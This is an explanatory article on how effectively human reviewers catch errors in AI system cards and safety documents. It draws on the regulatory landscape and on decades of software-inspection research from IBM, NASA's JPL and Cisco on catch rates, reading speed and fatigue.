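# How effective human review of AI system cards and safety documentation can be

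## Safety documents, their reviewers, and how a review is measured

Companies that build large AI models publish documents arguing that the models are safe enough to release. Human reviewers read these documents for errors, before or after publication. They include the authors' colleagues, outside specialists under contract, government officials and members of the public. Few people outside a company can test its models as thoroughly as the company can, so governments, customers and the press depend heavily on these documents.

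No controlled trial appears to have measured how many of the mistakes in that account reviewers catch. The nearest evidence comes from cases where someone counted what reviewers caught and missed. Engineers have studied software inspection since the 1970s, and medical journals have sent their reviewers papers with planted errors. An inquiry examined the safety case of a military aircraft in detail, and reviews and corrections of AI safety documents from 2025 and 2026 are on the public record.

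### The documents

A model card is a short summary of a single model. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists the usual contents: basic facts, intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones, performance measurements, descriptions of the training and test data, and ethical caveats. Meta's 2023 card for its language model LLaMA, for example, broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, its successor, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA observed that such unevenness makes it hard for readers to tell whether a developer is deliberately withholding information or doesn't have it.

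A system card covers a model and its safeguards, and reports how the developer tested it, what the tests showed and why the developer released it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reader's review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed on September 1 and has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog that reviews each major release. The blogger calls it a "model card". People use the two terms loosely, and in practice they now differ mainly in how long a document readers expect.

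Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, came between those two cards. Its summary is based partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic found no new worrying traits in Opus 5. Relying on the earlier assessment is a sensible way to save work, but a mistake in it could carry over to the assessment of Opus 5 without appearing in the newer card.

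An evaluation report has a narrower subject, a particular set of tests, and either the developer or an outside tester may write it. One example is the September 2024 report on OpenAI's model o1 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored a sample of 20 documents on advanced models, including this report and several developers' own cards, from 0 to 2 on how fully each disclosed various facts about the testing. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, 1.15 for how they had evaluated it, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. The low scores mean that a reader usually could not tell how much the testers had been able to see or who was paying them. They do not mean that the testing was poor, because the scores measure only disclosure.

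A risk report is a developer's argument about how large a given risk from its models is. It is in effect a safety case for that risk. One example is Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which Don't Worry About the Vase treats as necessary background to the Fable 5.1 card.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases predate modern AI and came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. BAE Systems, for example, prepared one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft in the early 2000s. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes AI safety cases as having the same parts. Each contains a specific claim, for instance that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", along with the test results that support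 the claim, the assumptions that connect the results to it, and the conditions under which it holds. A reviewer can challenge each of these parts separately, which is harder to do with a system card whose reasoning is spread over 300 pages.

### The readers

A document's first reviewers are the authors' colleagues, who know the data and can open the underlying files but also share most of the authors' assumptions. Some companies add an internal challenge team, whose job is to dispute the draft or the decision it supports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar role. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group. A team that leadership can override may find every error in a document and still lack organisational independence, which requires that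 a reviewer not answer to, depend on or need approval from the document's author.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several kinds of review that external reviewers do under contract. In replication testing, reviewers rerun some of the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. In a methodology review, they read the test designs and assess whether the tests measure what the developer claims. A biology quiz, for example, may measure textbook knowledge but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. In a holistic review, they check the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Replication often exposes faults in the original testing, such as an unnoticed bias in the scoring method, but the forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch errors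 in how the developer carried out the tests.

Regulators generally receive summaries and can ask for more. The public gets the finished document on release day, and some of its most diligent readers are unpaid and don't read all of it closely. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admits to skipping parts of the 319 pages and skimming what had changed little since earlier cards, and Don't Worry About the Vase also focuses on what has changed. A mistake that goes uncorrected in one card and is repeated in the next will therefore tend to get less scrutiny the second time.

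### What law and company policy require

As of December 2026 the law mostly compels companies to publish, and only occasionally compels anybody to check.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the American law already in force. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as this report. They must also publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess risk, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of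 any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. The Act requires the Office to review reports of safety incidents, but not system cards. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake of the kind reviewers look for will often not violate the Act.

Ziosi and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), describe the design as one that trusts companies to manage and disclose risks while empowering government to verify their claims. They say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. In September 2026 the state took a step toward this with laws that set up a framework and a registry for independent AI auditors, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The laws do not yet require model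 audits, and the registry need not be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its publication duties, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, are nearly the same as California's. The original version also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the legislature dropped that requirement when it amended the Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

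An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers to retain an independent auditor annually from January 1, 2028, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor will examine whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. That need not involve reading a system card line by line, so a company could pass the audit even if its card contained many mistakes.

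The European Union comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny before release. Its AI Act binds all providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice offers them a voluntary way to comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Those that sign it must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release and update it as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions, one for a model already shown to be comparably safe and one for a provider that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. These evaluators assess the model rather than check the report's text.

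Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

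Company policies vary more than the laws do. Using evidence collected up to early June 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. It urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to establish ways of auditing its framework. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no full safety framework.

### Four kinds of defect

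A defect is anything wrong, unsupported or missing that a careful reviewer of a document should raise. What it takes to find a defect varies greatly. Suppose a developer publishes a system card for a model called Heron.

A presentation error can be found from the document alone. For example, Heron's card gives the model's score on a virology test as 34% in a table and 43% in the text beneath, and any attentive reader can notice the mismatch without knowing virology.

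A reasoning error is a conclusion that the stated evidence does not support. The card reports that Heron scored below professional virologists on a written exam, and concludes that Heron could not help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. But a beginner may gain a lot from an assistant that is less skilled than a professional. The card contains all the evidence a reviewer needs to find this error, but the reviewer has to think about what the exam can establish.

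An omission is a relevant fact, hazard or test that the document leaves out. The developer plans to sell Heron with the ability to run code and browse the web, but the card covers only tests of Heron as a plain chatbot. Nothing in the card is false, so a reviewer can notice the gap only by comparing the card with what they know about the product or with a list of what such a card should contain.

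A source error is an error in the underlying data, code or training run that the document repeats or was written without knowledge of. For example, the card gives Heron's refusal rate on harmful requests as 98%. This matches the scoring program's output, but the figure is wrong because the program counted every request that timed out as a refusal. Rereading the card won't reveal the error, so somebody has to check the logs or run the test again.

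The boundaries are not always clear. A wrong number may come from a typo or a faulty program, and a reader who has only the public text often cannot tell which.

### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

The usual measure of a review is its detection effectiveness: the number of defects it found, divided by all the defects present when it began. If *F* is the number found and *M* the number missed,

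detection effectiveness = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose reviewers find 12 defects in a draft of the Heron card but miss 8 others, called escaped defects, which are discovered after publication. The review's effectiveness is 12 / (12 + 8), or 60%.

An overall catch rate can hide which kinds of defects a review misses. Suppose a review catches 12 of 20 defects, or 60%. The 12 it catches are 10 presentation errors and 2 reasoning errors, and the 8 it misses are 1 presentation error, 2 reasoning errors, 2 omissions and 3 source errors. The review then caught 91% of the presentation errors, half of the reasoning errors and none of the omissions or source errors. The 60% figure would be a poor guide to whether to trust the card's conclusions.

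The larger difficulty is *M*, which in practice counts only the misses discovered so far. If 4 more surface next year, the effectiveness of the same review drops to 12 out of 24, or 50%. Further discoveries can only lower the figure, so it is an upper limit. It also overstates the effectiveness of reviews of documents that few people read afterwards. With no later readers, *M* stays at zero and the review scores 100%. Source errors are especially likely to go uncounted, because most later readers have only the published text.

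Researchers get around this by planting defects. They insert, say, ten errors into a document, give it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers find. They then know the exact number of planted errors, but not how many mistakes the original already contained. Planted errors also have to be ones that someone can create by editing text, so they tend to belong to the first three classes rather than to source errors. Outside such trials, statistical methods can estimate how many errors reviewers missed from the overlap between their lists.

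Detection effectiveness also does not account for false alarms, which are complaints that prove mistaken when checked. A reviewer who marked every sentence in the Heron card as doubtful would score 100%, but the review would be useless. Two reviewers who find the same 12 real defects both score 60%, even if one raises 3 false alarms and the other raises 60. If the authors need twenty minutes to deal with each false alarm, they will spend one hour on the first reviewer's and twenty hours on the second's, probably in the last days before a release. They may stop reading the second reviewer's comments carefully, and some of the 12 real defects may be published as a result.

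## IBM's code inspections and the origin of the high catch rates

The catch rates that advocates of inspection quote most often, 82% and 93%, come from a software inspection procedure that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the early 1970s. Fagan had worked in hardware, where a design error that reached the factory meant scrapping the parts. Teams of engineers there studied finished designs and found many defects that testing had missed, as Fagan recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002). After moving to software in 1971, Fagan saw programmers spending much of their time fixing old mistakes, and tried team inspections there too. For three and a half years, Fagan's team varied the number of inspectors and their roles and measured the results, until further changes brought no improvement.

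### How an inspection works

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) sets out the procedure, and IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978) gives fuller instructions. A team usually has four members, all of whom look for errors. The moderator, a trained programmer from outside the project, runs the inspection. The author wrote the design or code. The reader talks the team through it, and the tester, who will later test the program, looks at it with that job in mind.

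An inspection can start only when the work meets written criteria for being finished. Code, for example, must already have compiled, meaning that a machine has translated it into runnable instructions without finding errors in it. This spares the inspectors the mistakes that a machine can catch. The inspection then has six steps:

1. Planning: the moderator makes sure the materials are ready, chooses the inspectors and schedules the meetings.
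2. Overview: the author explains the work to the team. IBM's teams usually skipped this for code, because the same people had already inspected the design.
3. Preparation: each inspector studies the material alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the types of error that turned up most often in recent inspections.
4. Meeting: the reader paraphrases the material, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error as missing, wrong or extra, and as major or minor, and cuts off any discussion of how to fix it. Meetings last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.
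5. Rework: the author corrects every error on the list.
6. Follow-up: the moderator checks the corrections. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

IBM wanted someone other than the author to do the reading, since authors can unintentionally explain an error away. At a design inspection, the reader was often the programmer who had to write code from the design and would therefore notice if it was unclear. Managers saw the results but were not supposed to judge programmers by them. Inspectors knew that their own work would be inspected too, and IBM expected them to play down each other's errors if careers depended on how many were found.

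Fagan also set limits on reading speed. He believed that teams found most errors in the meeting rather than in preparation, but later researchers disputed this.

### The 1976 results

Fagan tried the method with three designers and 13 programmers who produced part of an IBM operating system. In later testing, their part had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than a similar component whose developers had used walk-throughs, a looser kind of review led by the person who did the work. This comparison doesn't show what share of errors the inspections caught, but for one case in systems programming, Fagan estimated that inspections of the design and code together found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development.

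The 82% comes from an insurance company, Aetna Life and Casualty. In 1975 two programmers there wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected first the design and then the code. They found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing, in which programmers test each part separately, and preparation for the acceptance test turned up another 8 per thousand. No more appeared in the acceptance test or in six months of use. The inspections therefore found 38 of the 46 errors per thousand statements, which Fagan rounded to 82%. The figure combines two rounds of inspection, so either round alone would have found a smaller share.

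### Where the 93% comes from

*Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the 93% to a later article by Fagan about a 6,271-line program that seven programmers at IBM in the United Kingdom wrote in the language PL/I. Each of the famous figures therefore comes from one small program. By comparison, a typical release of AT&T's telephone-switching software in the 1990s added or changed about half a million lines and needed some 1,500 inspections.

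IBM's manual has a detailed report on what appears to be the same program, a system for tracking spare parts. The language and the exact line count match, although the manual describes a team of five. Inspectors found 136 major errors, which would make the program malfunction or fail to meet its specification, and 313 minor ones. Unit testing then found 41 errors, and system testing, in which testers run the whole program, found 11. Nobody reported any in the first six months of use, but IBM's staff still assumed that six more would eventually be found when they estimated the savings from inspection.

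These counts support very different catch rates:

| What counts as found and missed | Calculation | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors found; all test errors and the six expected later missed | 136 / 194 | 70% |
| Major errors found; all test errors missed | 136 / 188 | 72% |
| Major and minor errors found; all test errors missed | 449 / 501 | 90% |
| Major errors found; only system-test errors missed | 136 / 147 | 93% |

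The last row matches the published 93%, which suggests, but does not prove, that the published figure leaves out errors found in unit testing. Fagan counted unit-test errors for Aetna, and leaving them out would have raised its 82% to 100%. If the two reports describe the same program, 72% is the fairer figure to compare with Aetna's 82%.

The inspections also took a lot of time. The team and its moderator spent about 540 hours preparing for and holding them, or roughly four hours for each major error.

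### Errors nobody finds

Even the 70% figure excludes any errors that nobody found or expected to find. Such errors inflate the catch rate more when people search less thoroughly after the inspection.

Poor testing can inflate an inspection's reported catch rate. Suppose a program contains 100 errors and inspectors find 50, so the true rate is 50%. If thorough testers then find 40 more and users find 5, the reported rate is 50 / 95, or 53%, which is close to the truth. If careless testers find only 4 and users find 1, the reported rate rises to 50 / 55, or 91%, even though the inspectors did the same work and 45 errors are still in the program.

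Aetna's six months without a reported error are therefore hard to interpret. The program may have had almost no errors left, or its users may rarely have run the faulty parts.

An experiment in Korea found a real error of this kind. *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues, 1995) describes how three small teams used Fagan's method on four versions of a program that other researchers had already studied. The earlier researchers had run more than 1.1 million random test cases on each version, and three people had read each version's code. One of the new teams still found a previously unknown error in one version. When calculating the slope of a line between two points, the program replaced the horizontal coordinate of one point with the nearly equal coordinate of a third. Every earlier catch rate for that version had therefore used too low a total number of errors.

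The teams did less well on the 16 errors that were already known. The three teams had 48 chances in total to catch one and caught 22, or 46%. They also reported three errors in correct code. The test was hard because the programs were already very reliable and the remaining errors were presumably difficult to spot. Each team also had two members instead of four, no author to question, and at most three hours of briefing.

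### What other studies found

In *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) collected published catch rates ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. The highest figure, from the space shuttle's software, is the sum of two sets of inspections that found 85.4% and 7.3% of the defects. The lowest comes from an experiment that recorded the share of defects people found in their first two hours of reading.

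The average is a poor guide to what a well-run team can do. Sixteen of the roughly three dozen figures Wagner lists come from that one reading experiment, and all sixteen are 21% or lower. The others average about 44%, but many of them also come from experiments, including some in which people read alone instead of holding a full inspection with a moderator and follow-up.

Companies that inspected their own products usually reported higher catch rates. Briand and colleagues list 57.7% at the British computer maker ICL, 60 to 70% at a division of Hewlett-Packard and about 70% at Bull, another computer maker. On a project with 700,000 lines of code and more than 400 developers, design inspections found 54% of defects and code inspections 64%, while testing found 38%. The typical rate was probably lower, because companies whose inspections failed had less reason to publish. Briand and colleagues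 expected their data to come from companies that had had some success with inspections. The figures also leave out errors that nobody found.

Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, concluded that the benefits of inspection "are often overstated" and its costs understated. They mainly criticized the claim that inspections save money. Analysts who made this claim tended to assume that every error inspectors caught would otherwise have reached customers, when testers would have found some of them. These analysts also assumed that inspectors and testers find the same kinds of error, that each error caught early shortens testing by a fixed amount, and that results from the 1970s still held after two decades of improvements in tools.

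One of their examples is a Hewlett-Packard project whose inspections found 12 critical defects and 78 lesser ones. The company estimated that the inspections saved 618 hours, assuming that each critical defect would have taken 20 hours to find in system testing. But the project's earlier tests had taken about six hours to find each defect. At six hours per critical defect, the saving drops to 450 hours, which is over a quarter less than the company claimed but still five times the 90 hours the inspections took.

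Catch rates also depend on which issues are counted, because inspectors record many that testers cannot find. In a study of more than 100 industrial inspections that Porter and colleagues cite, 60% of the issues that teams recorded had no effect on how the software ran. Many were worth fixing because they made the code harder to maintain, but no test could have revealed them. Suppose inspectors record 100 issues, of which 40 affect how the program runs, and testers later find 20 more that do. The catch rate is 100 / 120, or 83%, for all issues, but 40 / 60, or 67%, for those that affect how the program runs.

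Porter and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Myers in which 14 graduate students inspected a program of more than 4,000 lines containing 45 planted defects. The students worked in phases, each devoted to one class of defect, and found 30 of the 45, or 67%.

### The case for the high figures

Fagan maintains that inspection works as well as the early results suggest, and that companies with disappointing results carried out only part of it. For example, they skipped the training or had no clear criteria for when a piece of work was finished. In Fagan's experience, giving the meeting even one aim besides finding errors made it noticeably worse at finding them.

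Each part of the procedure has a plausible purpose. Entry criteria keep unfinished work away from the inspectors, and a trained moderator keeps the team from drifting into redesign. Follow-up doesn't raise the catch rate, but it guards against the author failing to fix an error the team found, or fixing it badly. At Bull, inspecting the corrections halved the number of faulty ones. IBM's inspectors could also compare the code line by line with an approved design, and readers of a system card generally have no such reference.

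Training may matter, but the evidence is only suggestive. Briand and colleagues report that Standard Bank of South Africa and American Express found more than 50% of their defects using Fagan's method without trained moderators. That is well short of 82%, but their programs were larger and of a different kind, so training may not explain the gap.

Porter and colleagues' review describes a more direct test by Rifkin and Deimel. At the organisation they studied, inspections had reduced the number of errors that testers found but made little difference to the number that customers found. Rifkin and Deimel suspected that inspectors had learned to run a meeting but not to read a program. They compared three groups of 30 to 35 professionals, all familiar with inspection, one of which received a day and a half of training in reading code. Customer-reported defects then fell by 90% for that group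 and did not change for the other two. With only one trained group, something else might have caused the drop.

Fagan's defence is hard to test, because any poor result can be blamed on poor execution. Fagan also runs a company that sells training in the method. NASA still recommends inspections or peer reviews for all software that affects safety or mission success, but elsewhere the full procedure has fallen out of use. Jeary, Phalp and colleagues asked in *Can using Fagan Inspections improve the quality of specification in 2011?* why the software industry had abandoned it despite the evidence in its favour.

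## Reading speed and detection at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and after

Fagan developed inspection for designs and code, but a system card is mostly prose. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) adopted Fagan's IBM procedure in 1987, with small changes, and used it mainly on written documents, which makes their inspections a closer match. They recorded how many pages each inspection covered, so their data are evidence about how fast a reviewer can read before the review gets worse.

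### The 203 inspections

In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, Kelly, Sherif and Hops studied 203 inspections on five projects between February 1987 and April 1990. Only 34 covered code. The others covered requirements documents (which state what a program must do), designs, and test plans and procedures. Almost all the inspectors had taken a day-and-a-half course, and they used a checklist written for the type of document being inspected.

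The average inspection involved 5.2 people and 35.4 pages. It took 27.7 hours of staff time, including the time to fix what the team found. Inspectors found an average of 4.2 major and 13.0 minor defects, not counting the spelling and grammar errors they corrected. On average, finding a defect took 1.1 staff hours, and fixing and checking it took another half hour.

Documents from early in a project had the most defects per page. Kelly and colleagues fitted a curve to the four main types:

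defects per page = 3.19 × *e*<sup>−0.61*x*</sup>

Here *x* is 1 for requirements, 2 for architectural design (the overall structure of the program), 3 for detailed design and 4 for code. The curve gives these values:

| Document | Inspections | Defects per page, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | 23 | 1.7 |
| Architectural design | 15 | 0.9 |
| Detailed design | 92 | 0.5 |
| Source code | 34 | 0.3 |

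The curve combines major and minor defects. Across all 203 inspections, teams found 0.119 major and 0.377 minor defects per page. In code, they found 0.022 major defects per page, less than a fifth of the overall average.

These figures cover only the defects that inspectors found. Nobody counted the ones they missed, so the figures are not catch rates. The high figure for requirements may mean that those documents contained more defects, that their defects were easier to see, or both. The figures do show that trained readers can find many defects in technical prose. The most common concerned clarity, logic, completeness, consistency and functionality.

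Later NASA records suggest that many of the problems were omissions. In *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007) sorted 730 defects that inspectors had found in test plans, which are similar to the testing chapters in a system card. About 31% were completeness defects, such as a missing test case. Inspectors can evidently find some omissions, but the records don't show how many they missed.

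JPL's data on team size are harder to use. Larger teams found more defects per page, but the teams of seven and eight mostly inspected requirements, which had the most defects per page anyway. Kelly and colleagues took the result as support for teams of six or more on requirements and high-level designs. They also report that inspection teams found about three times as many defects per page of code as single reviewers did. The difference in code probably doesn't explain the teams' advantage, because new code usually has more mistakes and the single reviewers had entirely new code, while more than half of the teams' code was reused or modified.

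### More pages, fewer defects per page

JPL advised moderators to cover no more than 40 pages in an inspection meeting and limited meetings to two hours, so teams with more pages to cover had to go faster. At the average of 35.4 pages, a two-hour meeting would have covered about 18 pages an hour.

The more pages an inspection covered, the fewer defects the team found on each page. The decline was steeper for minor defects than for major ones, possibly because hurried inspectors passed over the minor ones first.

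However, the trend comes from pooling all 203 inspections, and differences between document types could produce some of it. If teams inspected requirements 20 pages at a time and found 1.7 defects per page, and inspected code 50 pages at a time and found 0.3, the pooled data would show fewer defects per page in longer inspections even if length made no difference within either type. This is plausible because Shull and colleagues found in one set of NASA data that teams inspected early documents in smaller pieces and found more defects in them.

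### The recommended speeds

NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) recommends that inspection meetings cover at most 15 pages an hour for plans and software requirements, and at most 20 for architectural designs, not counting title pages and tables of contents. NASA offers these rates as starting points for teams to adjust using their own records. It warns that teams reading faster become far less effective because they cannot understand the technical details.

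Fagan's limits for code are much lower. The University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, a teaching slide, lists the speeds usually taught for this style of inspection: 125 statements an hour when preparing alone and 90 to 125 an hour in the meeting. A standard JPL page had 38 lines. If each statement fills one line, 125 statements come to a little over three pages, so NASA lets people read prose four or five times as fast as Fagan let them read code. Parts of a system card may need to be read at closer to the speed for code, such as tables of test results, where any of the numbers could be wrong.

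### NASA checks its own rule

NASA later paid researchers to find out whether its guidelines still worked. For *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) collected records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects at five NASA centres. Only 627 had the data needed to compare reading speed with defects found. The guideline sets a range of speeds for each type of document, so a few of the inspections outside the range may have been too slow rather than too fast.

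| Average | Within the guideline | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found per inspection | 13.8 | 6.5 |
| Defects found per page | 1.84 | 0.30 |
| Staff hours per inspection | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Defects found per staff hour | 1.08 | 1.75 |

Inspections that kept to the guideline found about twice as many defects but took almost three times as long, so each defect took longer to find. A few inspections with extremely high counts raise the figure of 1.84 per page, but the difference also held in a statistical test that such outliers barely affect. *Evaluating Heuristics for Planning Effective and Efficient Inspections*, a later analysis of NASA's records, concluded that planners may have to choose between finding the most defects and using the least effort per defect. Finding the most defects usually matters more for a safety document, since a single missed error can undermine its conclusion.

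The benefit came entirely from older projects. Before 1995, inspections within the guideline found an average of 15.6 defects and the others found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Shull and Seaman had earlier reported that the guideline held for both periods, but they discovered that some centres had entered total staff hours where the form asked for the length of the meeting. After they corrected this, the data no longer showed a benefit for recent projects.

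That null result is weaker than it looks because only 23 of the recent inspections followed the guideline, and the test compared total defects, which depend on how much material a team covers. In the records for software that controls a spacecraft's orientation, for example, inspections within the guideline found fewer defects each (2.6 against 4.1) but more than twice as many per page (0.52 against 0.20).

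The later evidence is mixed. NASA's 2013 standard says that data from contemporary projects confirm the effect, citing a 2012 paper by Shull, Seaman and a colleague, but *Evaluating Heuristics* supports raising the recommended speed. In *Inspections for Systems and Software* (2011), Mastrofini, Diep and colleagues report an average of 15.4 defects found in design documents at the original page rate of 20, and 13.1 at a rate of 40. On these figures, doubling the limit would lose about 15% of the defects found, much less than the table above suggests. They also found that only 15% of contemporary projects kept to the recommended speed.

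### People reviewing alone

Most readers of a system card work alone. Programmers also work alone in the Personal Software Process, a training method in which they review their own work and log their time and every defect. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Programmers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Speed still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for each programmer's ability and other features of the process.

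*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), another analysis of data from these courses, found that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design. Both results come from authors checking their own work. The percentages may not carry over to an outside reader of a system card, who has neither the author's knowledge nor the author's blind spots.

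The best-known speed limits for modern code review come from Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software. It studied the software's use at the networking company Cisco and described the results in an article for CMCrossroads. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code, and the software recorded how long each review took. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at a time. Smart Bear recommended reading at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concluded that reviewers who went faster than 1,000 lines an hour were probably not looking at the code at all.

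The defect counts were less reliable than the timings. According to Conley, a blogger who summarised the full study, Smart Bear did not fully trust the defects logged in its own software. Its analysts instead read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, including improvements to code that already worked. Of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer defects per line than average.

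Smart Bear also noticed that reviewers found hardly any defects in the roughly 15% of reviews where authors had added explanatory notes. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed to. Smart Bear examined 300 such reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. The second remains a concern for system cards, which consist largely of the author's explanations.

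### Does fast reading cause the misses?

All these studies found that faster readers report fewer defects, at least in part of their data. The obvious explanation is that faster readers miss more, but people may also read material with fewer defects faster because they stop less often.

Smart Bear's rules of thumb show how this could happen. It expects reviewers to find about 15 defects an hour, and expects at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code but only 20 to 30 in mature code. At 15 defects an hour, a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour reports 50 defects per thousand lines, and one who reads 600 reports 25. The second reviewer could have the same speed and count after missing half the defects in new code or after finding every defect in mature code.

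Recording defects takes time too. Suppose two teams each read ten pages in 30 minutes and spend three minutes discussing and recording each defect. The team that finds 2 defects finishes in 36 minutes, a rate of about 17 pages an hour. The team that finds 20 takes 90 minutes, a rate of about 7 pages an hour. Both teams read equally fast, but the rates make it look as though the second team found more defects because it read more slowly.

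Kemerer and Paulk deal with these problems best. They measured the share of defects that a review removed rather than the number per line, so a fast review does not look poor just because the program had few defects. They also allowed for the possibility that better programmers work at a different speed. However, they did not assign speeds at random, and finding more defects may make a reviewer take longer.

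The JPL and Cisco analyses have no comparable controls, and neither does NASA's comparison of inspections inside and outside its guideline. Conley notes that in Cisco's records, different reviewers sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code, so the condition of the code cannot explain all the variation in speed. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would give reviewers the same document with planted errors but different amounts of time to review it.

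Reading speed probably affects detection, if only because nobody can check a calculation without stopping to work it out. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the sixfold difference per page in NASA's records is almost certainly too high an estimate. The hours spent on a review are still worth reporting alongside its findings because, as NASA points out, an inspection that took very little effort is unlikely to have found most of the defects. A short list of complaints after a quick read is therefore weak evidence that a document is sound.

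### Fatigue

IBM limited meetings to two hours, and NASA kept the limit. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (1993) required moderators to stop at two hours and continue another day. The 2013 version relaxed the requirement to a goal of about two hours, on the grounds that teams find far fewer defects after that.

NASA's records don't clearly support a two-hour limit on meetings. Shull and Seaman found that meetings of more than two hours produced an average of 23.6 defects, against 7.1 for shorter ones. Long meetings also produced somewhat more defects per page (0.88 against 0.62), but fewer per staff hour (0.8 against 1.7). Fatigue could explain the lower hourly rate, but so could larger teams. The data included only 36 long meetings, and some may have been several short sessions recorded as one. To measure fatigue directly, researchers would need to know when in a meeting each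 defect came up.

Smart Bear recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It got the 60 by dividing its limit of 400 lines by a speed of 400 lines an hour, and supported it by saying that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't measure tiredness. Sessions of one to two hours are a sensible custom, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact limit.

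### Hours for 10, 50 and 300 pages

NASA tells moderators to calculate inspection time from the amount of material. The table does this for three document lengths. The last row uses JPL's averages of 17.2 defects per inspection, 1.1 staff hours per defect and 35.4 pages per inspection, which work out to a little over half a staff hour per page.

| | 10 pages | 50 pages | 300 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
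| Meeting time at 15 pages an hour | 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| Meeting time at 20 pages an hour | 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 15 hours |
| Two-hour sessions at 15 pages an hour | 1 | 2 | 10 |
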